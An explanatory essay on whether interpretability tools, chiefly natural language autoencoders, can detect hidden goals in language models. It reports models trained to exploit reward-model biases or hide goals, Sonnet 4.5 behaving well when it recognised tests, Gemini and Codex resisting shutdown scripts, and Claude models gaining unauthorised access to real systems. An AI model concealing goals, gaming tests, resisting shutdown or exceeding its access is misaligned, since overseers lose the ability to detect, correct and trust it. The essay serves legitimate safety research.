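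The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what that model had learned from the documents. A developer could do the same with any suspect model, so this is a fair advantage. But the verbalizer may have read the idea of reward-model bias from the activation, or it may have recalled the idea after recognising the kind of recipe the documents discussed. Either way, an auditor would have a useful lead, but only the first explanation would support the claim that the model was thinking about reward models at that moment.

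With a detection rate of 13%, a clean result is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. In the earlier example, where one model in ten has a hidden goal, it lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.8%. If ten runs were independent, at least one would detect an existing hidden goal about 75% of the time, and ten failures would lower the probability to 2.7%. But runs that read the same wrong layer would tend to fail together, and somebody would have to recognise the one correct report among the ten.

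NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents about the biases. Those agents found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was nearly a distraction.

NLAs have had some success with simpler secrets too. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a single word. They gave NLAs the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most models. The method requires an earlier version of the model for comparison, as did the best results in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

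### False details

NLA explanations often make obviously false claims about the text, which researchers call confabulation. For example, one explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), an online forum post, reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA was accurate in 64% of its claims about the theme of a text, 28% of its claims about people and other entities, and 24% of its claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

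Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, which are more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time to test whether the reconstructor could be used to check them. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

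Bazzani and Mossing made the NLA for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, considerably more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. Their method can't reward accuracy about the model's motives, because the AI judge compares claims with the surrounding text and ignores claims about the model's inner state, which matter most to an investigator of hidden goals.

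### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld think the problem comes from the training objective. They distinguish words that identify an activation from words that describe what it does. In their example, one part of an explanation is that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to estimate the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part wouldn't change the error, and replacing it with a false motive would change the error only as far as the new words changed the estimate. The loss depends on the text z only through the reconstructor's estimate, R(z), so two texts that produce the same estimate earn the same reward, whatever they claim.

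The forum post tests this argument with two NLAs trained for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. Yet only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's were plausible given the text. Training had made the first NLA less accurate, since 21% of its claims were plausible at the start.

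In another run, Claude added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. Training therefore removes words that don't help reconstruction, but it can keep false words that do. The false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly and stayed close to its theme, which may have been enough for the reconstructor. An NLA trained only on the part of the summaries about the last token explained 67% of the variance. The model was small and the NLAs had little training data, so the figures for Opus 4.6 would probably be less extreme.

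In a draft paper, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to judge between competing accounts of an activation. The right account beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a copy of itself with one claim falsified in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own explanation as the right account, but such explanations often contain errors, which could have made the right and falsified accounts harder to tell apart.

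Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering experiments are the best answer to Šekrst and Geld. One returned to the couplet in which Lindsey and colleagues had found Haiku's "rabbit" latent. At the end of the first line, the explanation suggested that Opus 4.6 also planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

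h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, because some completions were odd or incoherent.

In the second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit didn't name the answer it produced. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't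 reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they support the reconstruction score. They think the new word identifies a different region of activation space, and that the evidence about what the activation does comes from steering the model, not from rebuilding the activation. They add that the difference vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty, which seems right. Adding the idea of a penalty could push a model towards odd numbers even if the original activation had played no part in its choice, and a random vector doesn't control for that. A stricter test would be to delete the claim about the reward from the explanation, remove only the corresponding difference from the activation and check whether the preference for even numbers disappeared.

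Hidden goals can be checked for independently even in models where no one planted them, so the claim that no such check exists goes too far. A goal that shapes behaviour lets an auditor predict what the model will do. If an explanation suggests that a model exploits reward-model biases, the auditor can find or invent other biases and test whether the model exploits them too. The researchers who planted this goal in a model did the same with five biases they had held back. The check is much harder when the goal has a rare trigger, because the auditor may never see the predicted behaviour.

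Bazzani and Mossing tested NLA explanations against a known cause. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. An AI judge then tried to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the square was the cause. Scores rose during the first 100 steps of training, but neither more training nor a better NLA design raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. That would fit Karvonen and colleagues' negative result on predicting the effects of edits.

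### Missing variance, single layers and cost

The Opus 4.6 NLA explained 61% of the variance, so, as with an SAE, the unexplained part could easily contain a hidden goal. The length of the text is also limited, which makes a faint goal less likely to be mentioned. If the direction for a goal carries 0.5% of the variance, mentioning the goal can raise the variance explained by at most half a percentage point, so training will favour almost any other phrase that raises it more.

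Bazzani and Mossing tracked how often an NLA's explanations mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without writing out its reasoning, and how well they revealed the period when a book was written. Both scores rose early in training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. A developer who trained an NLA for as long as its reconstruction score rose could therefore end up with a worse tool for audits.

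Each of the Claude NLAs reads one layer, so it can miss information that another layer contains. Bazzani and Mossing found that for six models trained to keep a word secret, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the word more often when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They then built a version that reads 28 layers at once, which was better at finding those six words and did about as well or better on their other tests. But it was still trained to reconstruct only layer 24, so its training did little to encourage mentions of information that mattered only in other layers.

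Training an NLA costs less than one might expect, given that it consists of two full language models. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about $1,700 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Frontier models are probably much larger, and each layer needs its own NLA unless developers use a multilayer design.

Reading the activations is the bigger expense. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens for one layer. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $25, and a verbalizer copied from a frontier model would cost more to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of anything much longer, or to monitor a model this way throughout its training.

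Bazzani and Mossing tried to save money by averaging activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This helped reveal that a model had invented a fact, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because signs of them were concentrated at the start of the model's turn.

### What words can capture

A method that writes in English might also miss things that have no good description in English, or that a language model can't put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which of a model's representations it is able to talk about. For each layer, they measured how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final-layer activations at the same token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts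 to get a matrix J, and then used the model's own method of choosing words:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales its input, and W converts a final-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The logit lens, one of the tools in AuditBench, leaves out J and so gives unreadable results in early layers.

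Each word has a direction, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. Most of a model's features lie outside the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, when the researchers blocked Claude's J-space, it still conversed normally, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but it lost its more complex reasoning.

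This is fairly encouraging for detecting goals that a model pursues by planning, because such goals would probably have to pass through the J-space, where directions correspond to words. In a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, the lists included "reward" and "bias", and in one trained to write malicious code they included "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, the lists included "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. That result also bears on Šekrst and Geld's doubt about awareness of testing, because the representation affected the model's behavior whether or not the model held a belief.

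Goals that work more like habits could be harder to detect in this way. A model might favour one political party through its choice of adjectives without representing that aim in a form it could state. Gurnee and colleagues' method also assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several words to express, although their paper describes extensions for phrases.

NLAs aren't strictly confined to the J-space, because the verbalizer receives the whole activation and can learn to describe parts of it that the original model never talks about. In the swapping experiment by Gurnee and others, the part of a concept's representation tied to words held only 6 to 7% of the variance. If the same is roughly true of whole activations, an NLA that explains 60% or more of their variance must be recovering a great deal from outside the J-space. It may recover some of this without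 describing it. The reconstructor is a language model, so when it reads that a text is about Korean history and breaks off in the middle of a name, it may produce much of the right activation by processing a similar text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know how much this limits NLAs, but they say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. They say, for example, that a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to state the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it.

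## From reliable detector to one imperfect safeguard

Doubts about using interpretability to find deceptive models predate most of the experiments on it. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that auditing models for deception with interpretability was out of reach. He saw no point in listing a model's features to look for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is merely good at recognising guns, and because dangerous abilities such as hacking come from many features acting together. He wrote that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, its researchers would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting.

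Segerie also quoted an argument by Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. Even an investigator who read the model's activations perfectly would then find no such plan. Segerie has since said that some of his claims are no longer correct and that SAEs made him more hopeful, though he still sees big problems with them.

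### Nanda's six reasons

In May 2025, Neel Nanda posted an essay, in a personal capacity, against treating interpretability as the path to reliable safeguards. Two months earlier, his team at Google DeepMind had reported its disappointing results on harmful requests. Nanda said he had once held the view he was criticising, and even the stronger view that interpretability was the only realistic path. The essay was partly a reply to Amodei's, and Nanda later added a correction because Amodei had not explicitly made the stronger claim.

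Nanda's target is high reliability against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggests, tentatively, that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He gives six reasons for thinking that human researchers won't get there with interpretability:

- The tools miss things, and researchers can misread what the tools do find.
- Without ground truth, researchers have to measure progress by proxies of uneven quality.
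- Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception would belong to the clean part, but he can't be sure.
- Finding evidence of deception is much easier than proving that there is none.
- Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated ones. Nanda thinks researchers can solve this, but probably with a lot of AI labour, which brings its own errors.
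- A capable model might learn to arrange its internal computations so that the tools can't read them.

He doesn't think black-box methods are more reliable than interpretability. Models can already tell when someone is testing them, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. He objects that people regard the flaws of black-box methods as fatal but those of interpretability as engineering problems. Black-box testers can also edit a model's reasoning so that it seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it, or question many copies separately and look for contradictions.

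Nanda makes one large exception to his forecast, for the case where AI systems do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research. They might inspect every latent in a dictionary or invent something entirely new, and he says he can't reason well about that case.

In the post, Nanda explicitly rejects abandoning the field and wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. Linear probes take little compute, so they could screen everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to slower checks. Steering could make behavioural tests more realistic, and SAEs could suggest explanations for strange behaviour that people then verify by other means. All of this could help with powerful systems that fall short of superintelligence, which he thinks is reason enough to invest.

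His standard is also far stricter than Amodei's goal for 2027. A tool that detected 60% of problems would arguably meet that goal but miss 400 times as many problems as one that detected 99.9%.

### Proving a negative

Better tools might fix several of these problems, but showing that a model has no hidden goal looks harder. Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. No percentage short of 100% would be enough, because the unexplained part could still contain the goal.

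One reply to Nanda's post suggested getting round this by building a version of the model from only the parts researchers understand and discarding the rest. If that version still worked well, nobody would need to know what the discarded part had contained. Nanda agreed that this might work in principle. But he pointed out that a reconstruction can carry information nobody has understood, for instance in the exact strength of each latent, and that parts which make sense individually may do something unexpected together.

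He worried mainly about whether anyone could do it. Another participant estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20 to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. GPT-4 performed worse when OpenAI replaced a single layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, which shows how much work remains.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Nanda's team turned this outlook into a research programme in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should show progress on the real problem. One example is identifying a goal that someone else has planted in a model. A proxy is good if success on it would change the researchers'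 minds about how much progress they have made.

The team blames its slow progress in 2024 on the lack of such tasks. It had designed SAEs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a given improvement would make possible. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

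The team's other main rule is to try the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. They changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, and Gemini then always complied. They stopped there and did not examine the model's activations. A later study by Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

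The team's main example of useful work on a model's internals comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey took a pair of contrasting prompts and derived a direction v that represented awareness of being tested. They then weakened it while the model worked:

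h → h − αv

Here h is the activation and α sets the strength of the change. The misalignment rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector. This surprised the Google DeepMind team, which would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make such steering easier.

Subtracting the vector only partly suppressed the awareness, so the rate without any awareness could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower, if the vector included concepts related to misbehaviour and subtracting it made the model behave worse for that reason. The team doubts this happened but considers it important to check. One check would be to subtract the vector in conversations that don't resemble tests and see whether the model misbehaves there too.

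The researchers used Sonnet's internals to repair a behavioural test that had stopped working, but they never read a goal from its activations. Repairing the test requires much less understanding than Amodei's "MRI for AI" would.

### The case for full understanding

Some people object that the pragmatic programme aims too low. One critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have named the uses of their theories in advance, let alone uses within ten years, and that requiring such plans will cause the field to miss its most important discoveries. Nanda's team concedes that open-ended research may produce the biggest insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They want reverse engineering to continue, but they think too many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work and that the next person to join would probably do more good elsewhere.

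Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, gave the fullest defence of the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer with a proper debugger can see many false assumptions at once, and Gao thinks full understanding of a model would give researchers the same advantage on questions such as whether it is scheming. He also expects this approach to stay useful for longer, because developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and future systems may be very different from today's.

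Gao argues that progress in ambitious interpretability work can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones an explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so the field has to start with weaker tests and move to stricter ones as techniques improve.

His main evidence is models that developers train to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which discourages superposition.

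The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, freezing everything else at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right quotation mark, needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. Freezing the rest of the model left performance on such tasks intact, while freezing the circuits ruined it. For a very narrow task, freezing everything outside the circuit comes close to running only the part of a model that people understand.

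Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so the signal gets weaker as the text gets longer. If two open brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.02 after 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is a good argument for understanding mechanisms, because a developer worried about hidden goals also needs to predict what a model will do in untested situations.

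Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers took roughly a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand. They say it will be infeasible to build frontier models this way or to interpret existing ones fully. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate a frontier model on a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception or goal-seeking. This might help developers examine a goal they already suspect, but not one with an unknown trigger.

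Even in sparse models, most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable short description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted weights one at a time and had a language model describe the text on which each deletion mattered. If a description is good, restoring the weight only where the description applies should undo most of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere should undo very little. For example, if deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and these two tests undo 0.009 and 0.001 of that increase, the description scores 0.9, above the pass mark of 0.75. On fresh text, about 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary model, Pythia-70M. Even a description that passes shows only when a weight matters.

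One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding of a model was possible. Answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer. If researchers accept answers that are only well supported, the ambitious programme starts to resemble the pragmatic one. This seems right for frontier models, though the commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they may apply better to very different future systems.

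### Anthropic, Potts and the critics of a modest role

Anthropic hasn't chosen between the two programmes. Its circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on commercial models, and its natural language autoencoders are useful in audits but don't explain any mechanism. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey prefers to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and uses a measurable task mainly to check the result at the end.

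Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field on broader grounds. He argues that neural networks are closed systems that people designed and can inspect completely, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He adds that researchers once dismissed neural networks themselves as a dead end. But he concedes that he has no safety success to cite. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and corrected its training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, no interpretability tool played a part. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, published shortly afterwards,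 fits that description well.

Some critics think even the modest role is oversold. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) distinguishes between judging the work by whether people learned something about the model and judging it by whether a safety measure improved. The essay argues that pragmatic researchers do the extra work that activations require, but compete against easier methods that don't use them. Projects then continue because a metric improved, even if nobody understands the model any better. The essay's main example is natural language autoencoders, which don't show which part of an activation produced an explanation and can describe reasoning that never took place.

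AuditBench supports part of this criticism, because its internal tools did no better on average than plain conversation. But a safeguard can be useful without explaining how a model works. The vector for Sonnet 4.5 showed researchers that a score of 0% was misleading, even though they learned little from it about how the model recognises tests.

Another objection is that finding a hidden goal may not be enough. One researcher replied to Nanda that a developer may also need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, or to use the model safely anyway, and that interpretability doesn't obviously help with either. A reader of a blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded instead that interpretability researchers should learn to explain why an alarm from a deception probe matters.

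### What a second safeguard adds

The value of an imperfect detector depends on which hidden goals it finds, as well as how many. Suppose behavioural tests detect 60% of hidden goals and interpretability detects 30%. Let s be the share of interpretability's detections that the behavioural tests missed. The share of goals that both miss is then:

0.4 − 0.3s

If the two methods fail independently, interpretability finds 30% of the goals that the tests missed, the same share as of those the tests caught. That makes s 0.4. The table shows this case and the two extremes, assuming that one model in ten has a hidden goal and neither method raises false alarms.

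| What interpretability detects | Goals that both miss | Chance of a hidden goal if both find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Only goals the tests also find (s = 0) | 40% | 4.3% |
| Goals independently of the tests (s = 0.4) | 28% | 3.0% |
| Only goals the tests miss (s = 1) | 10% | 1.1% |

Behavioural tests alone would also lower the probability to 4.3%, so the second method adds nothing when the overlap is complete. A tool that detected 10% of hidden goals, all of which the tests missed, would be much more useful to a developer than one that detected 30%, all of which the tests also found.

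Adding layers doesn't easily produce high reliability either. If every further safeguard also detected 30% of hidden goals, independently of the others, a developer would need 17 of them in addition to the behavioural tests to detect 99.9%. False alarms would also accumulate. Two independent methods that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models would together flag nearly 10% of them.

### Evidence on overlap

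Nanda hopes that interpretability will provide a signal that isn't closely correlated with the others. Published audits give only indirect evidence about this, some for and some against.

The best evidence for low overlap comes from a model Anthropic trained to please reward models. When agents had no access to the model's training data, those with a natural language autoencoder identified its goal several times as often as those without one, so the other tools alone would probably have failed in most of the cases where these agents succeeded. The autoencoder explanations for Opus 4.6 also mentioned testing in several evaluations where the model never said it suspected a test.

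AuditBench suggests more overlap, because its internal tools helped most with the models that were already easiest to audit.

The methods can also generally be expected to fail together, because activation-reading tools and behavioural tests both need a transcript in which the goal is active. Suppose nobody sets off the triggers for 35% of hidden goals, so both methods miss them. Even if the methods fail independently on the other 65%, with the same overall detection rates as before, both will miss about 38% of all hidden goals. That is much closer to the 40% expected if their failures overlapped completely than to the 28% expected if they were independent. Finding new situations to test would improve both methods, but running more tools on the same transcripts would hardly help.

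### Safety decisions in 2026

Developers now publish formal arguments about whether their models are safe to use, and Anthropic's resembles a portfolio. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. This means, roughly, a serious fault that runs through a model's behaviour and that nobody has found. The argument has four supports:

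- experience with earlier Anthropic models, which makes such a fault "unlikely";
- experience with training processes that people deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, which makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- the way Anthropic trained these particular models, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- the company's alignment assessment of the models, which makes it "unlikely".

Evidence from interpretability fits best in the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests, so even a strong result would strengthen only one of the four supports. The four supports combine into "very unlikely" only if they don't all share the same weakness, just as a second detector is less useful if it shares the weaknesses of the first.

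Anthropic makes a weaker claim about faults that appear only in certain contexts, such as a goal with a rare trigger. It argues that the expected harm from unknown faults of this kind is low, not that they are very unlikely to exist. It acknowledges that they may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also describes monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes, which could limit the damage from a goal that every detector missed.

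Model behaviour led Anthropic to change its overall risk judgement recently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the estimated risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the "low" rating.

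Those incidents also show how behavioural checks can fail. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations that were supposed to have no internet connection. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so the incidents aren't evidence of a hidden goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because an automated search had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

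Interpretability could not have replaced that first search. At the earlier estimate of $25 to explain every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer, covering 481 million transcripts of that length would cost about $12 billion, and covering only the flagged ones would cost $230 million. Expensive tools make more sense for the few cases that remain after cheaper checks, which is where Nanda suggested using them.

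Nanda regarded monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an easier way to gain safety than interpretability, but this check may be getting weaker. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought is harder to monitor in its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. Some people who replied to Nanda's post had expected this kind of monitoring to fail eventually, because future models might reason in a form that people can't read.

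Suppose such a change lowered the detection rate of behavioural tests from 60% to 40%, while interpretability still independently found 30% of hidden goals. In the earlier example, interpretability would then lower the remaining probability of a hidden goal from 6.3% to 4.5%, a larger reduction than the previous one from 4.3% to 3.0%. But the 4.5% left after using both methods would be higher than the 4.3% left by behavioural tests alone before the change.
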